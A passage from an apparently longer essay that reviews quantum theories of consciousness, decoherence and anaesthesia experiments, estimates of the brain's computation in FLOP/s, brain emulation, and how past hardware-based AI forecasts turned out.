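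*Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes how the theory's numbers have changed. In 1996 Penrose and Hameroff set the collapse time at 25 milliseconds, to match a 40-cycle-per-second brain rhythm that many researchers associated with consciousness. This takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in a joint superposition, out of about 10¹⁹ in the brain. Since 2014 they have also allowed for collapses after only 10⁻⁷ seconds. The superposition then has to survive for much less time, but a faster collapse requires a larger E_G and therefore more tubulins, about 10¹⁵, which is the number in roughly ten million neurons. To account for perceptions and thoughts, which take a tenth of a second or more, Penrose and Hameroff suggest that fast oscillations with slightly different frequencies combine to produce slower beats.

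Ma and Wang write that collapse times as short as 10⁻¹² seconds are feasible for the theory. But if the number of tubulins needed keeps rising in proportion as the time shortens, a collapse that fast would require 10²⁰ of them, ten times as many as the brain has.

### How long a superposition would last in the brain

Engineers who build quantum computers carefully shield their qubits and often cool them to near absolute zero. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007) points out that decoherence is still their main problem even so. The brain is warm and wet, which should make decoherence even harder to avoid there.

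Tegmark calculated how quickly decoherence, the loss of superposition through contact with the surroundings, would act in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions pass through a membrane roughly 10 nanometres thick. If the neuron were in a superposition of firing and not firing, each of these ions would be in a superposition of being inside and outside the cell. A collision with a single water molecule is enough to reveal which side an ion is on, so one ion would lose its superposition in about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, such collisions would happen a million times as often, and any one of them would end the neuron's superposition, so it would last only about 10⁻²⁰ seconds.

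Tegmark considered a kink in a microtubule, a boundary between differently polarized tubulins that moves along the tube. The kink carries about a thousand times the charge of an electron. The force on a nearby ion depends on where the kink is, and this destroys a superposition of the kink in two positions in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Tegmark concluded that the brain's thinking is classical, and that researchers who model the brain as an ordinary neural network are not making a fundamental mistake.

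In 2002 Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, accepted Tegmark's result for neurons but objected that Orch OR involves superpositions of tubulin shapes, not of kinks. They argued that the atomic nuclei in the two shapes need to be only about a femtometre (10⁻¹⁵ metres) apart, whereas Tegmark had used 24 nanometres. In his formula, the time a superposition lasts is inversely proportional to this distance, so the smaller distance makes it last more than ten million times longer. They also treated tubulin as having unevenly distributed charge rather than a net charge, and accounted for water weakening electric forces.

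The results differ enormously. The result in the last row of the table is based on the assumption that a gel of protein fibres and layers of ordered water shield bundles of microtubules.

| Superposition | How long it lasts | Process it would have to outlast |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron firing and not firing (Tegmark) | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ seconds | Firing, 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ seconds |
| A kink in two places (Tegmark) | 10⁻¹³ seconds | Crossing a short microtubule, 5 × 10⁻⁷ seconds |
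| Two tubulin shapes (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds | Collapse in the original theory, 2.5 × 10⁻² seconds |
| Two tubulin shapes, shielded (Hagan and colleagues) | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds | The same |

The corrected figures from Hagan and colleagues are very optimistic, although Tegmark did analyse a different model from the one Penrose and Hameroff propose. Their formula uses the electrical asymmetry of a single tubulin, but the original theory needs 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in the same superposition. More tubulins have more ions near them to record their state. If each tubulin has its own neighbouring ions, this kind of calculation divides the superposition's lifetime by roughly the square root of the number of tubulins. For 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, that reduces 10⁻⁴ seconds to less than a nanosecond.

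The femtometre separation is also questionable. Atoms in a warm protein constantly move at least ten thousand times that far, so two shapes that differed so little could hardly affect a cell differently. Hagan and colleagues themselves assume that a change of shape moves tubulin's mass by about a tenth of the radius of one of its two halves, or roughly 0.2 nanometres. At that separation, their unshielded estimate also drops below a nanosecond, even for one tubulin.

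They also object that Tegmark's formula makes superpositions decay faster as the temperature falls, while real ones last longer in the cold. The formula does this because Tegmark gave each nearby ion the smallest spread in position that quantum mechanics allows at a given temperature, and this minimum grows in the cold. A smaller spread makes superpositions last longer, so his assumption favors the quantum theories at body temperature. His formula isn't meant for temperatures near absolute zero.

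Hagan and colleagues also compare the brain to a laser, which stays coherent at room temperature because energy flows in faster than disorder builds up. Cells do supply chemical energy to microtubules, but a laser only has to keep its light waves in step, whereas a quantum computation has to preserve a particular entangled state.

Shielding creates another difficulty, because a quantum process that influences thought must at some point affect the neurons. Tegmark points out that its superposition would then decohere along with them. Hagan and colleagues answer that the gel around the microtubules sets during the computation and liquefies afterwards to let the result out. This is possible, but researchers would have to observe it in a neuron. Calculations alone probably won't settle the matter, because estimates of decoherence times differ widely. *Quantum Models of Mind* gives two more for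 microtubules, 10⁻⁹ seconds for one source of decoherence and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds for another.

### Microtubules and anaesthesia

Hameroff has long argued that anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disturbing quantum processes in microtubules. If so, a drug that stabilizes microtubules might make an animal harder to anaesthetize. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on eight male rats. The researchers repeatedly gave each rat the anaesthetic gas isoflurane and timed how long it took before the rat could no longer turn over when placed on its back. After an injection of the stabilizing drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average (95% confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), and seven of the eight were slower. Whoever took the measurements didn't know which injection contained the drug.

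All the sessions without the drug came first, though, so the rats might have become used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimate that this could account for at most about 40 of the 69 seconds. But four rats that never received the drug also ended up 69 seconds slower. That took about 70 days, though, while the main experiment followed rats for at most 22 days after the injection. When the researchers left out eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the main effect fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, and tolerance could explain nearly all of that. A second group of rats receiving dummy injections on the same schedule would have made the result much more convincing.

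Some evidence supports the effect. Ma and Wang report that a 2025 mouse study using other drugs that act on microtubules broadly replicated it. *Conscious active inference II*, which comes from the same laboratory as the rat study, calls the mouse result a dramatic confirmation. Cancer patients who had taken microtubule-stabilizing drugs needed more opioid painkillers during surgery and showed a stronger blood pressure response to the first cut, but they didn't need more anaesthetic.

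If these results hold up, they will show that isoflurane works partly through microtubules, but not that quantum effects are involved. Microtubules carry supplies to the synapses, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that an anaesthetic could reduce brain activity by disrupting this transport. Isoflurane also acts on many other parts of the cell. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice*, for instance, describes its effect on a channel that releases calcium. Khan and colleagues reply that Orch OR predicted a role for microtubules, while classical theories of consciousness made no prediction about it. This slightly favours Orch OR, but it would equally favour any other theory in which anaesthetics act on microtubules.

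### Light in microtubules

Other experiments do find quantum effects. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported signs of superradiance in microtubules at room temperature. In superradiance, many molecules share the energy of an absorbed photon in a superposition and release it faster together than any would alone. The evidence was that tubulin gave off a larger share of the light it absorbed after it had assembled into microtubules. Ma and Wang describe superradiance in networks of tens of thousands of tryptophans.

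In an earlier experiment, Aarat Kalra and colleagues measured how far absorbed energy travels from tryptophan to tryptophan. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives the distance as 6.6 nanometres, falling to 5.8 with the anaesthetic isoflurane and 5.6 with another, etomidate. Ma and Wang think it is hard to explain such a long distance by ordinary random hopping. Kalra's team suggested that the anaesthetics shorten it by changing the electrical surroundings of the tryptophans.

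These findings weaken the claim that quantum effects can't survive at all in warm biological material, but they fall far short of what Orch OR requires. The energy in Kalra's experiment travelled less than the length of a single tubulin, which is about 8 nanometres. The effect lasted around 10⁻⁸ seconds, and by the theory's own numbers a collapse that fast would require about 10¹⁶ tubulins in one superposition. Any superposition may not have lasted even that long, since a molecule can retain absorbed energy long after its quantum state has decohered. The light also excites electrons, which have very little mass, whereas Penrose's collapse depends on moving mass. The experiments used microtubules outside living brains, with an ultraviolet source that brains don't contain.

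Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group, which has worked with living neurons in culture, reports that microtubules resonate at frequencies from thousands to trillions of cycles per second, and that driving these resonances changes how neurons fire. Resonance alone does not show a quantum effect, because classical objects also resonate. Ma and Wang consider the work important support for the idea that microtubules affect signalling, but they note that other laboratories have yet to establish that the effect is stable, repeatable and of the quantum kind that Orch OR requires.

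### Looking for gravitational collapse underground

Physicists can also test objective reduction without studying brains. Lajos Diósi proposed a version in which gravity collapses superpositions by giving particles tiny random kicks. Charged particles give off radiation when they change speed, so if he is right, ordinary matter should emit very faint X-rays and gamma rays. Sandro Donadi, Catalina Curceanu and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory, where about 1,400 metres of rock block most cosmic rays. In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2020), they reported too little radiation for the simplest version of Diósi's model to be true.

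Some of the same physicists, including Diósi, then concluded in *At the crossroad of the search for spontaneous radiation and the Orch OR consciousness theory* (2022) that Orch OR is highly implausible if it relies on this simplest kind of collapse. Penrose can avoid this result because his version doesn't involve random kicks and predicts no radiation, which also means this kind of detector can't confirm it.

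A positive result from some other experiment would be a major discovery in physics. It would support the formula t = ħ / E_G, but not Penrose's further claims that the collapse is uncomputable and that brains use it.

### Nuclear spins, superpositions and the unity of experience

The physicist Matthew Fisher proposed in 2015 that the brain stores quantum information in the nuclei of phosphorus atoms. A nucleus has a spin, which makes it behave like a tiny magnet, and its surroundings disturb the spin far less than they disturb an electron or an ion. Fisher suggested that clusters of nine calcium ions and six phosphates protect these spins for seconds, minutes or longer. Two clusters with entangled spins could drift into different neurons. If they released their calcium at the same moment, both neurons would send signals together.

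Later calculations suggest that the entanglement would fade much sooner, and experimenters haven't observed it in such clusters. One group tested a consequence of the idea by injecting two forms of calcium into the brains of anaesthetized mice. Calcium-40 nuclei have no spin, but calcium-43 nuclei have one that should interfere with the phosphorus. Both forms lightened the anaesthesia by about the same amount. In other animal experiments, two isotopes of lithium had different effects on behaviour, but Ma and Wang point out that lithium affects neurons in several ordinary ways.

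In a 2018 study of mice, isotopes of the anaesthetic xenon with a nuclear spin were less potent than isotopes without one, even though their chemistry is nearly identical. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* (Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and colleagues, 2021) reproduces this difference with a model in which the spin of the xenon nucleus affects whether a pair of electrons recombines. The model describes a quantum effect on a chemical reaction, but not a computation.

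In *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) build on the xenon results and propose that a conscious experience arises whenever a superposition forms, whereas Penrose thinks it arises when one collapses. They want to repeat the xenon experiment on fruit flies and on brain organoids, which are small clumps of brain tissue grown from stem cells. According to the 2026 review *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, the results are not out yet. A clear difference between isotopes would show that nuclear spin affects anaesthesia, but researchers would still need to rule out chemical explanations like Smith's.

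Christian Kerskens and David López-Pérez claimed in 2022 to have found more direct evidence. They recorded a brain scanner signal that followed the heartbeat in people who were awake, and interpreted it as a sign of entanglement between nuclear spins. A critic replied that blood flow and other classical causes could produce the same signal. Ma and Wang found no independent replication.

David Pearce, who called classical computers "insentient zombies" in the LessWrong thread, bases his argument on the binding problem. Different groups of neurons respond to the colour, shape and movement of a ball, yet a person experiences a single red ball flying past. Pearce argues that a collection of separate classical parts could never have a unified experience, so the neurons must be in a joint superposition. Unlike Penrose and Hameroff, he accepts that decoherence destroys such states in far less than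 a trillionth of a second. He thinks each experience consists of a rapid succession of these states, and that sensitive enough interference experiments could one day detect them.

Tegmark replies to such arguments that classical systems can also act as wholes, as a guitar string does when its entire length vibrates. Hagan and colleagues answer that in classical physics the string is only a convenient name for many parts that push and pull on their neighbours. Their dispute is about what unifies an experience, which is a separate question from how a system combines information about colour, shape and movement well enough to catch the ball. A classical neural network can combine that information by feeding the outputs of separate parts into a common layer. Even if Pearce is right and a robot goalkeeper might feel nothing, it could still catch the ball.

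### From quantum effects in cells to a need for quantum computers

Cells depend on quantum mechanics, but so do the transistors in a laptop, which is still a classical computer. Quantum mechanics determines how every molecule in a cell holds together, and cells in the retina can respond to individual photons. Plants may use superpositions to move energy from sunlight, and birds may sense the Earth's magnetic field using entangled electrons.

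The brain would be a quantum computer only if it kept many qubits in superposition, entangled them in a controlled way, and arranged the interference so that useful answers became more likely. The xenon and tryptophan experiments didn't test for any of this. Showing that the brain does this would take evidence such as an entangled state that spans many neurons and changes what a person decides.

Even that discovery wouldn't show that artificial intelligence needs a quantum computer. Evolution works with the materials that cells can make, and engineers often do the same job in another way. For example, a magnetized needle can find north without the entangled electrons that a robin may use. Intelligence would need quantum hardware only if the brain used it for something that classical computers couldn't do, or even approximate, with a practical amount of computing.

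## How much computation a human brain does

Even if the brain works classically, AGI might need more computation than silicon chips could affordably supply. Most estimates of how much it would need start from the brain, because only the brain already does the full range of tasks AGI would have to do.

AI Impacts (2015), a group that researches the future of AI, found published estimates of the brain's computation ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. One leading GPU is a thousand times faster than the lowest estimate, but matching the highest would take ten trillion GPUs.

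*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares four methods of estimating the answer, drawing on consultations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, counted the operations that neurons and synapses seem to perform, scaled up from programs that do the work of one part of the brain, used the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit, and looked briefly at how fast neurons communicate. Counting operations gave him a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain at any task, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. He warned that he isn't a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

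An amount of computation that is enough to match the brain may be far more than necessary. Carlsmith compares the brain to the only known bridge across a river. Someone who counts 100,000 bricks in it learns that 100,000 are enough, but not whether a better design would need half as many. The language model with 100 billion weights described earlier can write fluent text, though it can't do everything a brain can. To produce ten tokens a second, which is faster than people talk, it would need only 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s, a fifth of the low end of Carlsmith's range.

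A fast enough computer still needs the right program. Biologists have had a wiring map of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm in a wide range of situations, and a lack of computing power didn't seem to be the main reason.

### Counting spikes at synapses

When a neuron fires, an electrical spike travels along its output fibre to its synapses, where it can release chemicals that raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. The size of the change depends on the strength of the synapse. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the receiving neuron fires too. A computer can imitate the effect of one spike at one synapse by adding the synapse's strength to a running total, which takes one FLOP. It doesn't have to multiply the strength by the size of the signal first, as it would in an artificial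 neural network, because a spike either arrives or doesn't.

The total is therefore

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

With 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike per second and one FLOP per spike, the estimate is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. All three factors are uncertain. Most estimates of the number of synapses lie between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates used about 100 as the average. But Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of just 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith therefore assumes an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

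One FLOP per spike may be too few, because a spike's effect on the receiving neuron takes time to build up and fade. Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per spike to calculate this effect and at least 10 more for learning. Carlsmith uses 100 as a generous upper figure.

| Synapses | Updates per synapse per second | FLOP per update | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 | 1 | 10¹⁴ |
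| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 | 10¹⁵ |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |
| 10¹⁵ | 1,000 | 1 | 10¹⁸ |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 | 100 | 10¹⁹ |

The row with 1,000 updates per second describes a simulation that recalculates every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived. Some brain simulations work this way, but a program that skips idle synapses avoids most of this computation.

The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, at least a thousand times fewer than synapses, but simulations usually repeat this calculation every millisecond or more often. A simple model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith suspects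 that this model is more detailed than necessary.

He expects other processes to add little. A simple rule for strengthening or weakening a synapse takes perhaps three to five FLOP per update, and new synapses grow too rarely to matter much. Neurons also send slower chemical signals that affect whole groups of cells. Glia, the brain's other cells, may also process some information. They are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy, so it would be surprising if they did most of the brain's computation.

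### Whether a neuron is more than a switch

Neurons receive most of their inputs on branching fibres called dendrites, which can produce spikes of their own. When several inputs reach the same branch at about the same time, their combined effect can differ from the sum of their separate effects. A neuron can therefore do more than add up its inputs and fire above a threshold, and counting one FLOP per spike leaves this out.

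Dario Amodei, who advised Carlsmith and now heads the AI company Anthropic, argued that a neuron's branches add little computation. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs and applying a threshold or similar function takes 10 FLOP. Adding all the inputs and applying the function once takes 1,010 FLOP. If ten branches each add 100 inputs and apply the function, and the cell body then combines their outputs in the same way, the total is 1,120 FLOP. Because a tree can't have more branching points than inputs, even the most elaborate neuron would take only about 11 times as much computation as the simplest. But both neurons in this comparison process every input at every time step. If a program instead processes synapses only when spikes arrive but has to recalculate hundreds of branches every millisecond, the branches could raise the total a hundredfold or more.

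David Beniaguev and colleagues found evidence for a much higher figure. In work first released in 2019 and published in 2021, they trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a single neuron from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. They gave the model random inputs, and the network had to predict its voltage and spikes millisecond by millisecond. Accurate predictions required a network with seven layers of 128 units each. The difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse whose response depends on the voltage already there. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

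Carlsmith calculated how much computation the seven-layer network would need. Each of the 128 units in its first layer takes in 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps, so that layer requires about 5.7 million multiplications. The other six layers bring the total to about 9 million multiplications per millisecond, plus an addition for each. This is roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons. The larger figure is 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range and would require about two million leading GPUs.

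Two other estimates also come to about 10²¹. In 2015, Dettmers counted operations that dendrites and other parts of the neuron might perform. In 2006, Jack Tuszyński, who co-wrote the reply to Tegmark about decoherence, counted changes of state in microtubules. They counted different things, so the agreement is probably a coincidence.

The seven-layer network was enough to predict the model neuron, but Beniaguev's team acknowledged that a much smaller one might exist. They also required very precise predictions, and the brain may not depend on that precision. And a system can be hard to predict without being good at computing. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to forecast it. As a better test, Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed teaching a real neuron a task suited to such a network, like recognizing handwritten digits. If the neuron succeeded, the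 simple estimates would look far too low.

Estimating an unfamiliar machine's computation by counting its parts can also give a figure that is much too high, as Carlsmith shows with a GPU from 2017. It has 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it would take 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so this estimate is 200,000 times too high. Much of the brain's detail may likewise add little to its computation. In recordings of local networks with thousands of neurons, about ten variables can capture most of the activity, perhaps because many unreliable cells carry the same signal.

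### Scaling up from the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec avoided counting synapses by looking at what a piece of the nervous system accomplishes. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement. Moravec knew from his work on robot vision that detecting an edge or a movement in one small patch of an image took about 100 calculations. The retina sends its results to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, and he assumed ten updates a second:

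10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

He took the brain to be about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gave 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

The result depends heavily on how one scales up from the retina to the brain. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would reduce the estimate to 10¹² or 10¹³. It has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, which would give 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵. Moravec preferred to scale by size because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. But the retina probably learns less than the rest of the brain, and its signals travel mostly in one direction.

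Moravec also left out some of what the retina does, such as anticipating where a moving object will be, adapting to changes in light, and responding when an expected flash doesn't come. More recent neural networks that predict the spikes of individual retinal cells would need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole retina, or 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. Carlsmith doubts that Moravec's omissions explain all of this difference. One of the retinal models uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict how 2,500 cells respond to tiny black-and-white images, but he notes that a network can recognize objects in larger, full-colour pictures ten times a second with about half that. Reproducing the spikes of nerve tissue can evidently take far more computation than performing a useful visual task.

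Another estimate starts from image recognition, which both computers and the visual cortex do. If a computer needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for this task and the task takes up a thousandth of the brain's capacity, the whole brain would do the equivalent of 10¹³ FLOP/s. If the task takes up a millionth, the estimate rises to 10¹⁶. Nobody knows the right fraction. In mice, the same cells in the visual cortex respond both to what the animal sees and to how it moves, so it isn't clear which cells to count.

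### Estimates from energy and communication

Erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Since the brain runs on about 20 watts, it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If matching the brain takes no more than one FLOP per bit erased, this is also a ceiling on the FLOP/s needed. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind persuasive but not conclusive. Simulating a process that erases very little information, such as water flowing through a pipe, can take a great deal of arithmetic.

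Carlsmith reports that AI Impacts started from communication instead, comparing how many messages pass between neurons with how many pass between the parts of several supercomputers. If the brain had the same ratio of arithmetic to communication as those machines, it would perform about 10¹⁶ to a few times 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The brain might do much more communication relative to arithmetic than supercomputers do, in which case this estimate is too high.

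### Copying a brain at different levels of detail

Brain emulation, Hallquist's example, reproduces the internal processes that lead to a brain's outward results, whereas an ordinary simulation only has to reproduce the results. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) describes how engineers might scan a particular brain and run an emulation of it. The engineers would need to know the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes, but not how the parts together produce intelligence.

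Emulating a brain to create AI would take a lot of computation, because people who don't know how the brain works don't know which details they can leave out. When programmers simulated a 1970s microprocessor transistor by transistor, the simulation ran at a thousandth of the original's speed on a computer whose clock was a thousand times faster. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a brain rise steeply with the level of detail.

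| What the emulation includes | FLOP/s | Leading GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 10 million |
| Concentrations of chemicals in the cells | 10²⁵ | 10 billion |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 10²⁸ |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop held in Oxford by Sandberg and Bostrom's institute, participants thought the most plausible levels of detail for emulating a brain were those requiring 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The poll covered only people interested enough in brain emulation to attend. If the highest level were necessary, emulation would be impractical on today's chips. Someone building AGI by other means wouldn't have to copy the brain's chemistry, just as a programmer can write a calculator without simulating transistors.

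### Noise and chaos

Some people object that chaos makes it impossible to emulate a brain on a classical computer. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until two nearly identical copies behave completely differently. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that the brain is probably chaotic, since even three connected neurons can be. When Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed one spike out of millions in a large simulated network, the whole pattern of firing reorganized within half a second. A digital emulation would soon behave differently from the brain it copied, because it has to round its numbers and no scan is perfectly accurate.

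A brain restarted from nearly the same state would also depart from its earlier course. Its synapses are unreliable, and at some of them a spike may have only a 10% chance of releasing any neurotransmitter. People still recognize their friends and speak their language despite this noise. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore propose that an emulation should match a course the original brain could have taken, not the exact one it would have taken. It can do this if its errors are smaller than the brain's natural noise. Similarly, climate models can produce realistic winters even though they can't predict whether it will rain on a given day in ten years.

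The model still has to accurately reproduce whatever keeps the brain stable. Otherwise, small errors could build up into behaviour that no healthy brain shows, such as a permanent seizure. AGI doesn't require predicting exactly what a particular person will think next week. Chaos rules that out, even with a quantum computer, because nobody can measure the starting state of a brain exactly.

### Memory and wiring

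Carlsmith's figures assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy. He notes that memory and data movement are often tighter limits than FLOP/s.

One study found that a synapse's strength holds at least 4.7 bits of information, while others suggest one bit or less. At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would take about 60 to 600 terabytes. A direct copy would also have to record which of 10¹¹ neurons each synapse connects to, which takes another 37 bits per synapse and brings the total to roughly 500 to 5,000 terabytes. One leading GPU could supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but it has only a few hundred gigabytes of memory, so storing even 500 terabytes would take well over a thousand of them. Storing the synapses in Izhikevich's brain simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so he had the program recreate the connections at every time step.

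The machine would also have to move data. At one spike per neuron per second, it would have to deliver 10¹¹ spikes every second, each to thousands of synapses, many of them on other chips. GPUs read long, continuous stretches of memory much faster than they fetch a few bytes at a time from scattered places. A copy of the brain's wiring could therefore run far more slowly than its FLOP count suggests. Artificial networks largely avoid this problem because their weights are stored in dense matrices.

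### The computation in 30 years of life

A brain estimate in FLOP/s concerns running an intelligent system, not training one. For a rough comparison with training, one can add up everything a brain does while a person grows up and learns a profession. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s the total is

9.5 × 10⁸ × 10¹⁵ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

Over 30 years of human life, Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives totals of 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP, and the figure based on the seven-layer network gives about 2 × 10³⁰. Training the hypothetical language model with 100 billion weights would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the central estimate for those 30 years.

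However, the same amount of computation doesn't produce the same amount of learning in a model as in a person. That model read 10 trillion tokens. A person who heard or read 50,000 words a day would take in about 550 million words in 30 years, nearly 20,000 times fewer, though they would also take in a great deal through sight, sound and touch. Today's training methods evidently need far more text than people do.

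People also inherit the brain's general layout and its rules for learning through their genome. The genome can hold no more than about a gigabyte of information, which is far too little to specify the strength of every synapse. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at the layout and the learning rules, and the 10²⁴ FLOP don't include that search.

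## What growth in processing power has predicted about AI

Since at least 1970, people have estimated the brain's computing power and extended the trend in computer prices to predict the year an affordable machine would match it. Enough of those predicted years have passed to check how well the method works.

### Turning a price trend into a date

The method needs a target speed, the speed that a given sum buys today, and the time that speed takes to double:

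year = current year + doubling time × log₂(target speed / current speed)

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set the target for matching the brain at 10¹⁴ calculations per second, a figure he had worked out from the retina. By his account, the computers available to individual AI and robotics projects had reached 500 million instructions per second by 1998. Reaching the target required a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings. Speeds had been doubling every year, and at that rate computers would reach the target by 2016. At one doubling every 18 months they would reach it by 2024, and at one every two years by 2033. Moravec predicted that computers would reach it in the 2020s, and expected home computers to be powerful enough before 2030.

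The predicted date depends less on the estimate of the brain's computation than on the assumed doubling time, because an error in the doubling time applies to every doubling. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Moravec assumed, the date is only 3.3 doublings later, or about three to seven years. Carlsmith's whole range of estimates for the brain, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, covers 13 doublings.

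The formula gives a date only for hardware, so forecasting AI with it also requires assuming that somebody will have a suitable program by then. Moravec defended this assumption by citing the history of AI research. Computers got much cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but AI budgets shrank and the number of research groups grew, so a typical project still had only about a million instructions per second of computing power. He considered that barely enough to match an insect, and progress was slow. After 1990 the projects' computers began to double in speed each year, and programs were soon reading print, recognizing speech and driving across the country.

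### How the hardware forecasts turned out

The statistician I. J. Good made one of the first forecasts of this kind. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), he predicted in 1970 that a machine as capable as a person would appear in 1993, give or take ten years, based on an estimate that the brain has 10¹² neurons and an assumption that components would keep shrinking. No such machine had appeared by 2003.

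In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec first estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ calculations per second and predicted that a $1,000 computer would match it by 2030. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) compared the brain with the world's fastest supercomputer instead. His lower target was Moravec's later estimate of 10¹⁴. For the upper target, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10¹⁷.

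The inventor Ray Kurzweil, like Moravec, considered how much computing power $1,000 would buy. In 1999 he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it around 2020. He repeats this forecast in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used an estimate of 10¹⁶ and arrived at 2023.

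The price of a recent machine helps check these dates. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimate that Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had $7 billion worth of hardware and a speed of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That is about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000. The research organization Epoch AI reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023.

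| Forecast | Speed and machine | Forecast date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ for $1,000 | By 2030 | Reached by 2025 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | Before 2030 | About 2028 at the current rate |
| Bostrom, lower target | 10¹⁴, fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | Reached by 2005 |
| Bostrom, upper target | 10¹⁷, fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | Reached by 2019 |
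| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | About 2020 | 700 times short in 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | About 2023 | 350 times short in 2025 |

These comparisons are rough, since a 16-bit FLOP isn't the same as an instruction on a 1998 computer. Adjusting for inflation would nearly halve Kurzweil's shortfalls. Gaming graphics cards give more arithmetic per dollar than a data centre does, and some that launched at about $1,000 already exceed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Moravec's and Bostrom's predictions did well by any of these measures.

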